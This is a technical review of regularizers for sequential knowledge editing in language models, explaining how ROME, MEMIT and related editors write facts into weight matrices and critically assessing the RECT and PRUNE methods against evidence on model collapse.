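# Spectral and relative-change regularizers for repeated edits to language model weights

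## How repeated edits accumulate in one weight matrix

Knowledge editing techniques change particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. For example, an edit should make a model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle", and change nothing else about the model. Such edits are useful because facts go out of date, models contain errors, and retraining a large model for every correction is too expensive. Many of the best-known editors add a small computed matrix, the edit update ΔW, to one or a few of the model's weight matrices.

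A single edit of this kind usually does little harm. In sequential editing, a user applies many edits to the same model, and each edit is calculated from the weights the previous one produced. After hundreds or thousands of edits, the model often loses both the edited facts and its general competence. Researchers have responded with regularizers, which are rules that limit how far the accumulated updates can distort the matrix. Some discard small changes, some limit singular values, and others penalize or cap the size of the update. These methods rest on conflicting explanations of what goes wrong. Comparing them requires one formula, a few quantities from linear algebra, and caution about what the published scores measure.

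### The edited matrix as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, passes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to that vector the output of an attention block, which draws on earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each token alone. The feed-forward block consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix widens the vector, typically fourfold, and the second returns it to its original width. In GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in many editing experiments, the vector has 1,600 entries and the input to the second matrix has 6,400.

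Editing methods change that second matrix, the output projection W, which maps an input key k to an output value v = Wk. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a linear associative memory. The key represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value encodes what the model has learned about it. In this view, pretraining has fitted W to map a great many keys to their values as closely as a single matrix can.

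They supported the picture with an experiment called causal tracing. They gave GPT2-XL about 1,000 factual statements, added random noise to the subject so that the model tended to lose the answer, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. This is why editing methods usually change feed-forward matrices in early or middle layers and take the key from the subject's last token.

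### The two steps of an edit

Editors in this line work in two steps, which Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* as an unusual kind of fine-tuning. First, gradient descent searches for a target value v_new, a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at the last token of "Space Needle". The model's weights stay fixed during this search. Meng and colleagues run the search over many versions of the prompt with random text in front, so that the model gives the new answer in different contexts, and they penalize changes in the model's completions of "Space Needle is a". The key is the average input to W at the subject's last token over about 50 short random texts that end in the subject.

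The second step writes the pair into the matrix with a closed formula:

ΔW = (v_new − v_old)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here v_old = Wk is the matrix's output for the key before the edit, so the edit must change that output by v_new − v_old. C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, in practice a sample of Wikipedia, and it shows which key directions the model uses often. Multiplying by C⁻¹ makes the update smaller along those directions. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the top of the fraction is a column times a row, which gives a matrix. The bottom is a single number that scales the update so that ΔW k equals v_new − v_old exactly. Of all updates that satisfy this equation, the formula gives the one with the smallest average squared change in the outputs for ordinary keys. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same row, so ΔW is called a rank-one matrix.

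A 2×2 example shows how an edit to one key can affect others. Let C be the identity matrix I, which treats all key directions as equally common. The formula then simplifies to ΔW = (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / (kᵀk). Take W_0 = [2 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the key k = (1, 1). W_0 maps k to v_old = (2, 1). Suppose the target is v_new = (2, 3). The correction v_new − v_old is (0, 2) and kᵀk is 2, so ΔW = [0 0; 1 1]. The new matrix W_1 = [2 0; 1 2] maps k to (2, 3), as intended. It still maps (1, −1), which is at right angles to k, to (2, −1). But the key (1, 0) overlaps with k, so its output changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1), even though the edit was not meant to change it.

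A second edit now gives the key (1, 0) the target (4, 1). The update is [2 0; 0 0] and the matrix becomes W_2 = [4 0; 1 2]. The second edit succeeds, but the first key now maps to (4, 3) instead of (2, 3). Real keys have thousands of entries, so they can overlap less, but some overlap is hard to avoid, and the formula has no term for the keys of earlier edits. After n edits the matrix is W_n, and the accumulated update W_n − W_0 is the sum of all n updates, including their side effects.

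### Norms and the condition number

Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, stretching each by its own factor. These factors are the singular values, and the paired directions are the singular directions. For a diagonal matrix with positive entries, the singular values are the diagonal entries and the singular directions are the axes, so W_0 = [2 0; 0 1] stretches the first axis by 2 and the second by 1. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 2. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values, here √5 or about 2.24.

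The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, here 2. It measures how much small errors in an output can grow when the input is computed from it. Replacing the 1 in W_0 with 0.01 raises the condition number to 200 but lowers the Frobenius norm only from 2.24 to 2.00. Recovering the second entry of the input now means dividing by 0.01, so an error of 0.001 in the output becomes an error of 0.1 in the recovered input.

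The two edits above change these quantities as follows.

| Matrix | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_0 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| W_1 | 2.56 | 3.00 | 1.64 |
| W_2 | 4.16 | 4.58 | 2.16 |

Both norms rise with each edit because both target values are longer than the outputs they replace, while the condition number first falls and then rises. This toy example shows that a matrix can grow without becoming ill-conditioned. A regularizer that limits the norms does not necessarily limit the condition number, or vice versa.

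### The base editors

A base editor is the method that computes the update before any regularizer acts on it. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), by Meng, Bau and colleagues, uses the formula above to write one fact into one matrix, so that the key maps exactly to its target value. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts in one calculation. MEMIT replaces the exact match with a least-squares compromise between the new pairs and the outputs for ordinary keys, and it spreads the change over several layers (six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J).

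*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, which is to preserve old outputs while memorizing new ones. When both were limited to single edits in one layer of GPT2-XL, a stabilized version of ROME scored 89.57 overall and MEMIT scored 89.51. The paper also introduced EMMET, which matches new facts exactly, as ROME does, but handles batches of up to 10,000 facts. EMMET has to invert a matrix built from the keys of the batch. This matrix was often ill-conditioned, so EMMET adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry to stabilize the calculation. The condition number of this matrix is different from the condition number of the edited weights.

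*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) estimates from 100,000 Wikipedia facts which key directions the model already uses, then adds a projection that removes the part of each update that would act on them. In theory, this leaves the outputs for keys in those directions unchanged. But almost no direction is completely unused, so the method treats a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01. The projection is also approximate because the sample of keys is finite, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out.

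MEND computes weight updates with small auxiliary networks rather than a closed formula. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) describes how these networks are trained in advance to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted update. Accumulated edits also degrade MEND. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), it deteriorates as the edited weights move away from the pretrained ones and eventually cannot edit at all.

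### What counts as one edit

In single editing, the experimenter makes one edit, tests the model, and restores the original weights before the next edit. Batch editing puts many facts into one update. Sequential editing applies each update to the weights left by the previous one. Most sequential experiments also use batches, so the published number of edits can overstate the number of weight updates. Fang and colleagues edit 2,000 facts in batches of 100, which makes 20 updates. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues use the same batch size for their 10,000 edits, which makes 100 updates. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, edit one fact per step through whole datasets, and so update the weights up to 20,877 times.

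"Two thousand edits" can therefore mean 20 writes or 2,000. Dividing the 2,000 writes by 100 doesn't make them equivalent to 20 batch writes, because a batch update stores more than a rank-one update, and because the least-squares calculation reconciles the facts within a batch, while a basic editor doesn't reconcile facts across batches. A single comparison can include both kinds of writes. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) gives MEMIT and AlphaEdit 100 facts per step but runs ROME, which cannot take batches, 100 times in a row.

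### Datasets and scores

The two most widely used datasets are CounterFact and ZsRE. CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to edit into the model, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. A typical record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and ten "neighborhood" prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) contains questions with answers, paraphrases of those questions, and unrelated questions.

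Efficacy measures whether the edit succeeded, and generalization measures whether it also holds for paraphrases of the edited prompt. Locality, which many papers call specificity, measures whether other facts stayed the same. The overall score on CounterFact is usually the harmonic mean of the three. Researchers often report fluency as well, which drops when the model starts repeating itself. The ZsRE locality test is insensitive because it uses an unrelated fact, and edits tend to damage related facts first. Meng and colleagues tested seven editing variants on GPT2-XL in the ROME paper, and all of them scored between 23.2 and 24.9 on this test, compared with 24.2 for the unedited model.

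General abilities are measured by performance on tasks unrelated to the edits. Fang and colleagues use six tasks, and later work has largely followed them. The tasks are classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST), detecting paraphrases (MRPC), judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable (CoLA), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and NLI), and taking a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects (MMLU).

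The two datasets define efficacy differently, and readers who miss this can mistake a wreck for a partial success. On ZsRE the new answer must be the model's top prediction. On CounterFact it only has to be more probable than the old answer. The records are false statements that the model starts out disbelieving, so an intact model scores very low before editing. A ruined model has no view either way and lands near 50%, like a coin. Liu and colleagues report both states for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, before editing and after MEMIT had worked through each full dataset one fact at a time:

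| Llama-3-8B | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE generalization | ZsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.18 | 9.39 | 89.79 | 36.11 | 35.06 | 32.09 |
| After MEMIT | 50.95 | 50.95 | 49.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The rise in efficacy from 7 to 51 in the first column is misleading, because the ZsRE columns show that the model answers almost no questions correctly. The CounterFact figures also point to this failure. Efficacy and generalization are identical, and efficacy and locality add up to 100, as expected if the model's preference between two answers no longer depends on the question. This also means that the overall CounterFact score bottoms out around 50, not zero.

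### Collapse

Collapse is the steep loss of edited facts and general abilities after many edits. Fang and colleagues found that their comparison editors' scores on all six general tasks fell rapidly towards zero after 2,000 facts. Liu and colleagues define the collapse point as the first checkpoint at which the overall CounterFact score is 60 or lower. That threshold is not far above the floor, and the actual break may come anywhere between that checkpoint and the previous one. The idea that collapse comes from putting too many facts in one matrix does not fit the evidence well. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential and batch editing on a Llama-3 model. Sequential MEMIT and sequential AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. The weights can hold that many new facts if one calculation places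 them all, so the damage must come from the way separate updates accumulate. The edited matrix typically grows in norm over these updates, perhaps because the target values grow with it, and a regularizer can limit that growth. If the growth causes collapse, limiting it should prevent collapse. If the growth is a by-product of something else, such as updates that ignore earlier ones, the regularizer may allow some more edits without fixing the underlying problem.

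## The view that edits alter too many weights, and the relative-change filter RECT

An early explanation for the damage was that each edit changes the matrix more than the new fact requires. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied four editors to GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models, then tested the models on eight unrelated tasks, including arithmetic problems, summarization and dialogue. Scores fluctuated and fell as edits accumulated. A single edit with KN, which changes individual neurons associated with a fact, brought LLaMA-1's scores close to zero on every task.

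Gu and colleagues attributed these losses to overfitting. In their account, the editor changes the weights so much that the model fits the new fact too closely, including its noise, and gets worse at other tasks. Each further edit adds more excess change. They measured the weights but inferred the overfitting.

### Changes in the weights of GPT-2 XL

They measure the relative change δ = |ΔW/W| separately for each entry of the matrix. A δ of 0.1 means the edit changes a weight by a tenth of its size. Over 100 random single edits with ROME, 20% of the entries had a δ above 0.077 and 10% had one above 0.171. They then applied edits in sequence and compared the result with the unedited matrix using the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all entries.

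| Edits | Manhattan distance | Entries with δ above 0.077 | Entries with δ above 0.171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

The distance grows sevenfold over 15 edits. Fifteen unrelated updates of equal size would increase it by a factor of about √15, or 3.9, and 15 identical updates by a factor of 15. So either the updates partly reinforce each other or some are much larger than others.

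Gu and colleagues also concluded that a single update might be quite sparse, with a minority of entries carrying most of the edit. The table is weak evidence for this, because the ratios of changes to weights can be very uneven even when the changes are not sparse. If the weights and their changes were independent and normally distributed around zero, their ratios would follow a Cauchy distribution, which has many very large values because some weights are close to zero. When 20% of the ratios exceed 0.077, this distribution puts 9% above 0.171, and the measured share was 10%. Multiplying every change by seven puts 74% above 0.077 and 51% above 0.171, close to the measured shares after 15 edits. The figures show that the accumulated update grew quickly relative to the weights, but they are about what one would expect from an edit spread over the whole matrix.

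### How RECT trims an update

RECT (RElative Change in weighT) is a post-hoc regularizer, a rule that trims or shrinks an update after the base editor has computed it. It works as follows for each edit or batch of edits:

1. The base editor, such as ROME or MEMIT, computes ΔW as usual.
2. RECT calculates δ for every entry of ΔW.
3. It keeps the k% of entries with the highest δ at their full values.
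4. It sets all other entries of ΔW to zero and adds the trimmed update to W.

The rationale is that the entries with a high δ hold the main content of the edit, while the others mostly hold noise. At k = 40, each edit leaves 60% of the weights untouched, although the next edit can change some of those. A trimmed update generally misses the target value, which ROME's full update matches exactly.

Gu and colleagues compared RECT with the untrimmed update and with two other ways of reducing it. One kept a random 40% of the entries, and the other compressed the update to the same share with principal component analysis (PCA). At k = 40, RECT kept over 94% of the untrimmed editors' efficacy and generalization, improved locality, and did better than both random selection and PCA. At k = 20, editing performance suffered, which they attributed to the loss of important parts of the edit.

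RECT also preserved general abilities better than the untrimmed update on most tasks, including summarization and question answering, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. The more entries RECT set to zero, the better the model kept its general abilities. This supports the view that smaller changes do less harm. It is weakerSupport for the claim that RECT removes overfitting, since any method that shrinks the update might have the same benefit. All the edits came from ZsRE, and Gu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown whether RECT works for larger numbers of edits.

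### Large relative changes can be tiny changes

RECT keeps the updates with the largest relative changes and discards those with the smallest. It does not penalize or cap large relative changes, although its name suggests a limit. For example, suppose two weights of 0.001 and 1.0 have updates of 0.0005 and 0.2, which give δ values of 0.5 and 0.2. If RECT keeps half the entries, it retains the update of 0.0005 and drops the update of 0.2. With an input of 1 to each weight, the full update would change the output by 0.2005, while the trimmed one changes it by 0.0005, about 0.25% of the intended correction. Trimming leaves the largest relative change at 0.5.

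The effect is less extreme over millions of entries. Under the bell-curve assumption above, the 40% of entries with the highest δ contain about 70% of the update's summed squares, compared with 40% for a random selection. This would explain why RECT beat random selection even though δ is a poor guide to what an entry contributes. Selecting the 40% with the largest absolute changes would keep about 87%, but Gu and colleagues did not test this. By the same estimate, RECT at k = 40 lowers the Frobenius norm of an update by only about 16%.

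*SCAN* (2026), which presents a later editor, criticizes RECT for making sparse edits without analyzing more deeply which components are responsible for the model's answers. Some evidence suggests that single matrix entries are the wrong unit for making edits sparse. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a learned mask that removes some of the edited weights in GPT-2 XL and moves the model's internal activations back towards what they were before the edit. The removed weights cluster in particular output dimensions of the matrix.

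Relative change may be more informative when measured along directions than in single weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the hidden outputs of feed-forward layers changed along each principal direction, then divided that change by the usual strength of the signal in that direction before editing. In layer 5 of a Llama-3.1 model, the singular values of these outputs ranged from 194 down to about 0.000003, so a change in a weak direction can be tiny in absolute terms but much larger than the original signal. With ROME, larger relative changes correlated with lower efficacy (a rank correlation of −0.86) and lower locality (−0.91). Neither correlation was significant with AlphaEdit.

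These correlations don't establish that the distortion causes the loss of performance, because both tend to increase as edits accumulate. If it does, a regularizer should remove large relative changes, at least along weak directions. RECT has no step that does this, and in the same study it scored zero on every editing measure after sequential edits to a reasoning model.

### Overfitting and oversized edits as separate problems

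Edited models do overfit, and researchers can measure this directly. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) asked edited models questions that involved the new fact but had a different answer. For instance, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. On such questions, the unedited GPT-J gave the edit's target an average probability of 0.27%. ROME raised this to 41.03% and MEMIT to 25.80%.

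But this kind of overfitting is different from collapse. The same ROME edits also raised the average probability of the correct answer from 5.20% to 17.96%, so the model was partly using the new fact as intended. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the training objective, which rewards the new answer to one particular prompt. In ROME and MEMIT, that objective shapes the target value, and RECT is applied only afterward. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) proposes stopping the search for the target value early, which addresses the problem closer to its source.

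A single edit can also change the weights too much. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports "disabling edits", ROME edits that move the weights about a thousand times further than ordinary ones and wreck the model even when they are the first edit it receives. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently traced these edits to ROME's code. The formula requires the same averaged key throughout, but the code used the key from the bare prompt in some places.

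When the subject is the first word of the prompt, the two keys can differ so much that the denominator of the formula is close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal edits. RECT helps little here, because keeping 40% of the entries of an update that is hundreds of times too large still leaves a very large update. Using one key consistently raised GPT-J's overall CounterFact score after 5,000 sequential edits from 57.53 to 80.20.

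Gu and colleagues did not separate disabling edits from ordinary ones, so this error may have contributed to some of the losses they observed with ROME. But it can't explain all of them, because Gupta and colleagues found that after the correction, updates still grew and general abilities still declined as edits accumulated, only more gradually.

### Editing Anchor Compression

A later method also writes only selected components of an edit, but it selects them in the target value instead of the weight matrix. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RECT, was also motivated by growth in the weights. It reports that sequential editing of GPT-2 XL increased the sum of absolute weights in the edited matrix by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%.

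Editing Anchor Compression (EAC) first runs half of the usual search for the target value. It then scores each component of the value by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss for that component. The score estimates how much the component matters to the new answer. EAC keeps the components that score above a threshold, called "editing anchors", and sets the rest to zero. The second half of the search adjusts only the anchors, with an added penalty that keeps their values small. Unlike RECT, EAC can therefore adjust the components it keeps to compensate for those it removed.

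EAC makes single edits somewhat less effective. On CounterFact, it lowered MEMIT's efficacy on GPT-2 XL from 90% to 80%, though ROME lost only two points. In sequential editing, Xu and colleagues report that EAC preserved over 70% of general abilities and retained edits better than the base editors alone. General abilities still declined after many edits, which they attribute to the noise that each edit still adds.

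*MEMOIR* (2025) chooses which parameters to write based on the activations each prompt produces. Different prompts then tend to use different parameters, so their edits overlap less. EAC and RECT also select parameters, but they have no comparable mechanism to keep successive edits from overlapping.

### A true penalty on relative change

A regularizer that penalized relative change would add a term such as λ Σ (ΔW/W)² to the editor's objective, where the sum runs over all entries and λ sets the penalty's strength. A cap would limit every δ to a set maximum. Either method would tend to suppress the changes that RECT keeps. In the two-weight example, the update of 0.0005 contributes 0.25 to the sum and the update of 0.2 contributes 0.04, so the penalty would mainly suppress the smaller update, which RECT keeps.

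No published editing method appears to penalize relative change. The established alternatives act on absolute change. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* adds a penalty on the norm of the update to MEMIT's objective. AlphaEdit also has a regularization term, and *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that the strength of this term largely determines whether updates stay bounded or grow by many orders of magnitude. *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams* (2022) describes two penalties for repeated fine-tuning: an L2 penalty, which treats squared changes to all weights equally, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes more heavily in weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

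A relative-change penalty would have the same form as EWC, with 1/W² in place of the measured importance of each weight. It would protect weights near zero most strongly, whether or not the model depends on them. This is hard to justify without evidence that small weights are especially important, which Gu and colleagues' measurements do not provide.

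## The view that the matrix becomes ill-conditioned, and the singular-value restraint PRUNE

In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) attributed collapse to a rising condition number. They argued that repeated edits make the edited matrix ill-conditioned, and that each new edit then disturbs the stored facts more than the last. They proposed PRUNE (Perturbation Restraint on Upper bouNd for Editing), an early post-hoc regularizer that shrinks the largest singular values of the whole accumulated update, whereas RECT decides entry by entry which changes to keep. Several of PRUNE's designers had also worked on RECT.

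### How far a key must move

Most facts in the matrix are unrelated to any given edit, so their keys should keep producing the same values. Ma and colleagues measure how much an edit disturbs these facts by holding the value fixed and asking how far the key would have to move for the edited matrix to return it. If Wk = v before the edit, they look for a shift Δk such that (W + ΔW)(k + Δk) = v. A large shift relative to k means the edit has badly disturbed the link between key and value.

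For example, W = [2 0; 0 0.01] maps the key (1, 1) to the value (2, 0.01). If an edit adds 0.01 to the top-left entry, the first entry of the key must fall from 1 to 0.995 to produce the same value. If the edit adds 0.01 to the bottom-right entry instead, the second entry of the key must fall from 1 to 0.5. The two edits are the same size, but the key shifts about a hundred times more in the direction that W stretches least.

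Theorem 3.1, which comes from the standard theory of matrix perturbations, puts a ceiling on the shift:

‖Δk‖/‖k‖ ≤ κ̂‖E₁₁‖/‖W‖ + Ψ(κ̂E₁₂/‖W‖) + κ̂²(‖E₂₁‖/‖W‖)(g(v)/η + ‖E₂₁‖/‖W‖)

Double bars denote the length of a vector or the spectral norm of a matrix. E₁₁ is the part of ΔW that acts on input directions W already uses, and E₁₂ is the part that acts on those W maps to zero. The function Ψ(F) = ‖F‖/√(1 + ‖F‖²) grows with ‖F‖ but stays below 1. The factor κ̂ equals ‖W‖ times ‖W̃₁₁⁻¹‖, where W̃₁₁ is the edited matrix restricted to the directions W used before the edit. So κ̂ is large when W stretches some direction a lot and the edited matrix stretches another very little.

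The last term concerns outputs that W could not produce before the edit. (The published statement has E₁₂ in this term, but the proof gives E₂₁.) The term drops out in this setting because the edited matrix has fewer outputs than inputs and Ma and colleagues assume it has full rank, so it can produce every output. E₂₁ is then empty, and g(v), which measures how much of v lies outside the range of W, is zero.

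Theorem 3.2 bounds κ̂ using the ordinary condition number κ = σ_max/σ_min, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of W. If γ = 1 − κ‖E₁₁‖/‖W‖ is positive, then κ̂ ≤ κ/γ. A higher condition number therefore allows a larger shift for an update of the same size relative to W. In sequential editing, W is the matrix left by the previous edit, so if its condition number keeps rising, the 201st edit can do more harm than the first.

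### Singular values of Llama-2 during editing

Ma and colleagues edited the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 one CounterFact fact at a time with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. With all three editors, the condition number of the edited matrix rose quickly, especially after many edits. The largest singular value kept increasing while the smallest stayed almost the same. They traced this to growth in the largest singular value of the accumulated update.

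| Editor | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

With MEMIT, the condition number triples between 10 and 100 edits, then rises fortyfold over the next 100. General abilities also decline slowly at first, then rapidly. Ma and colleagues found that sharp rises in the condition number often coincided with sharp drops in performance.

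This is suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of the condition number from that of the spectral norm. When the smallest singular value doesn't change, the condition number is the spectral norm divided by a constant, so any score that tracks one will track the other equally well. The absolute size of the update may be the simpler explanation. In separate tests on ZsRE, MEND's performance broke down after about 10 edits, MEMIT's somewhere between 50 and 100, and ROME's after about 100. In the table, the largest singular value is 14.1 for MEND at 10 edits, 15.6 for MEMIT at 50 and 15.6 for ROME at 100. These values are close, but with four checkpoints and two different datasets, the match could be a coincidence.

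### How PRUNE restrains the accumulated update

PRUNE needs a copy of the unedited matrix W and works as follows:

1. Subtract W from W_n to get the accumulated update, and decompose it into its singular values σ̂ and singular directions.
2. Compute σ_max, the largest singular value of W.
3. Leave every σ̂ at or below σ_max unchanged.
4. Replace every larger σ̂ with log_α(σ̂) − log_α(σ_max) + σ_max.
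5. Rebuild the update from the new singular values and the old directions, and add it to W.

Ma and colleagues restrain the accumulated update because shrinking the singular values of W_n directly would also damage what the model learned in pretraining.

If σ_max is 20 and α is 1.2, MEMIT's 935 is 46.75 times σ_max. The logarithm of 46.75 to base 1.2 is about 21, and adding this to σ_max gives a new singular value of about 41. A higher α shrinks the value more, so with α = e, 935 becomes about 24. Ma and colleagues used 1.2 in most experiments and e for MEMIT on the Llama models. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), which uses PRUNE as one of several editors, applies the same formula to MEMIT's update with a plain logarithm. Ma and colleagues also tried a linear rule that halves the excess over σ_max, which would reduce 935 to 477.5. This rule helped much less than the logarithm after many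 edits.

When σ_max is small, the logarithmic rule can increase singular values instead of shrinking them. Just above the threshold, it shrinks them only if σ_max exceeds 1/ln α, which is about 5.5 for α = 1.2. If σ_max were 2, the rule would raise a singular value of 3 to 4.2. With α = e, the rule shrinks all singular values above the threshold as long as σ_max is above 1.

PRUNE can preserve the edits only if the large singular values contain little that the edits need. Ma and colleagues argue that these values mostly contain repetition. In their example, N edits all set the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" to "Biden". If each edit adds the same matrix, the largest singular value grows N-fold, though one copy would have been enough.

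In sequential editing, however, ROME writes the difference between the target value and the matrix's current output. After the first such edit, that difference is close to zero, so the second should add almost nothing. The example instead fits edits that a user computes separately from the unedited model and then adds together. Real sequential edits may still overlap in other ways, such as through similar keys or target values, but the example doesn't show how much of a large singular value is redundant.

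### PRUNE's effect on edits and general abilities

On ZsRE, MEMIT brought LLaMA-2's scores on the general tasks to nearly zero after 100 edits. With PRUNE, the scores stayed close to those of the unedited model, and the model retained the edits much better. PRUNE helped MEND far less, delaying severe damage to the model only from about 10 edits to about 20. Ma and colleagues say that PRUNE preserves general abilities but concede that "it does have an upper limit determined by the unrestrained editing method".

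They also edited LLaMA-2 with ROME on ConceptEdit, a dataset of edits to the definitions of concepts instead of to individual facts. These edits degrade the model faster than factual ones. Each cell below gives the score without PRUNE, then with it.

| Edits | Reasoning | Inference | Efficacy | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.1 / 89.4 | 24.7 / 63.5 | 49.2 / 75.7 | 35.7 / 71.7 |
| 50 | 20.7 / 85.2 | 0.7 / 50.5 | 55.4 / 56.5 | 19.9 / 73.2 |
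| 100 | 12.3 / 90.8 | 0 / 53.2 | 28.3 / 46.2 | 5.7 / 64.1 |
| 200 | 0 / 72.9 | 0 / 46.2 | 10.1 / 35.8 | 5.3 / 46.7 |

After 200 edits, the reasoning score is 72.9 with PRUNE and 0 without it, but the task is easier than its name suggests because the prompt includes a hint before the request for the final number. The inference task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50. PRUNE's score of 46.2 on that task after 200 edits may mean only that the model still answers in the right format.

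Even with PRUNE, efficacy falls from 75.7 after 20 edits to 35.8 after 200, so most of the edits are lost while the model can still do the reasoning task. The result at 20 edits is better evidence for PRUNE's rationale, because shrinking the update raised efficacy from 49.2 to 75.7. If the large singular values had held mainly the content of the edits, shrinking them should have lowered efficacy.

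In these experiments, Ma and colleagues applied PRUNE once, after the last edit. They also tested applying it several times during a run of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact. The two schedules gave almost the same results after 100 edits. After 500 edits, efficacy was 84.6 with several applications but 56.8 with one, not far above the 50 that a ruined model gets by chance. The score on open-domain questions was 23.0 with several applications and 17.9 with one.

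One likely reason is that repeated use gives the base editor weights that PRUNE has restrained, so later edits start from a less distorted matrix. Applying PRUNE once at the end can't undo the effects of computing hundreds of edits on a distorted matrix. Repeated application still treats the distortion after it has appeared, and Ma and colleagues did not test it beyond 500 edits. Published scores for longer runs disagree. A 2026 comparison by several of PRUNE's designers reports a reliability of 0.79 after 4,000 edits, while *BetaEdit* (2026) reports zero after 5,000.

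### Gaps in the perturbation argument

PRUNE may work for reasons other than those given by the theorems, which only bound how large the damage could be. The bound can double while the actual shift stays the same or falls, so a rising condition number shows only that severe disturbance is possible. Showing that it occurs would require measuring the shifts for facts the edits should not have touched. Ma and colleagues come closest with an analysis of 200 ROME edits, which compared the values of the first 100 edited facts with those the final matrix returned. The values had moved far without PRUNE and little with it. But the analysis covered edited facts, compared their values along only two principal components, and did not test whether the condition number predicted the movement.

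The theorem also describes a shift that does not occur in the model. Earlier layers produce the key, so editing one later matrix leaves the key fixed and changes the value by ΔWk. Ma and colleagues themselves note that ROME leaves the keys unchanged. The value moves by at most ‖ΔW‖‖k‖, which does not depend on the condition number. The condition number matters only if the movement is measured relative to the old value, which can be very short when W scales the key by a small factor.

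The theorem also assumes that k is the shortest key that produces v. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has 4,800 more inputs than outputs, so it maps at least that many independent directions to zero. Real keys can have large components along those directions, which this assumption excludes.

The bound also requires γ to be positive. Since κ/‖W‖ is 1/σ_min, γ equals 1 − ‖E₁₁‖/σ_min, so the relevant part of the update, E₁₁, must be smaller than the smallest singular value of W. When it is half that size, the first term of the bound already allows the key to shift by 100% of its length, and as it approaches σ_min, the bound goes to infinity. Ma and colleagues checked that individual updates were much smaller than ‖W‖, the largest singular value, which is a far easier condition to meet, especially when W is ill-conditioned.

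PRUNE acts only when the accumulated update has a singular value larger than the largest singular value of W. An update that large is not a small perturbation of W, so the theorems give little guidance on what restraining it should achieve.

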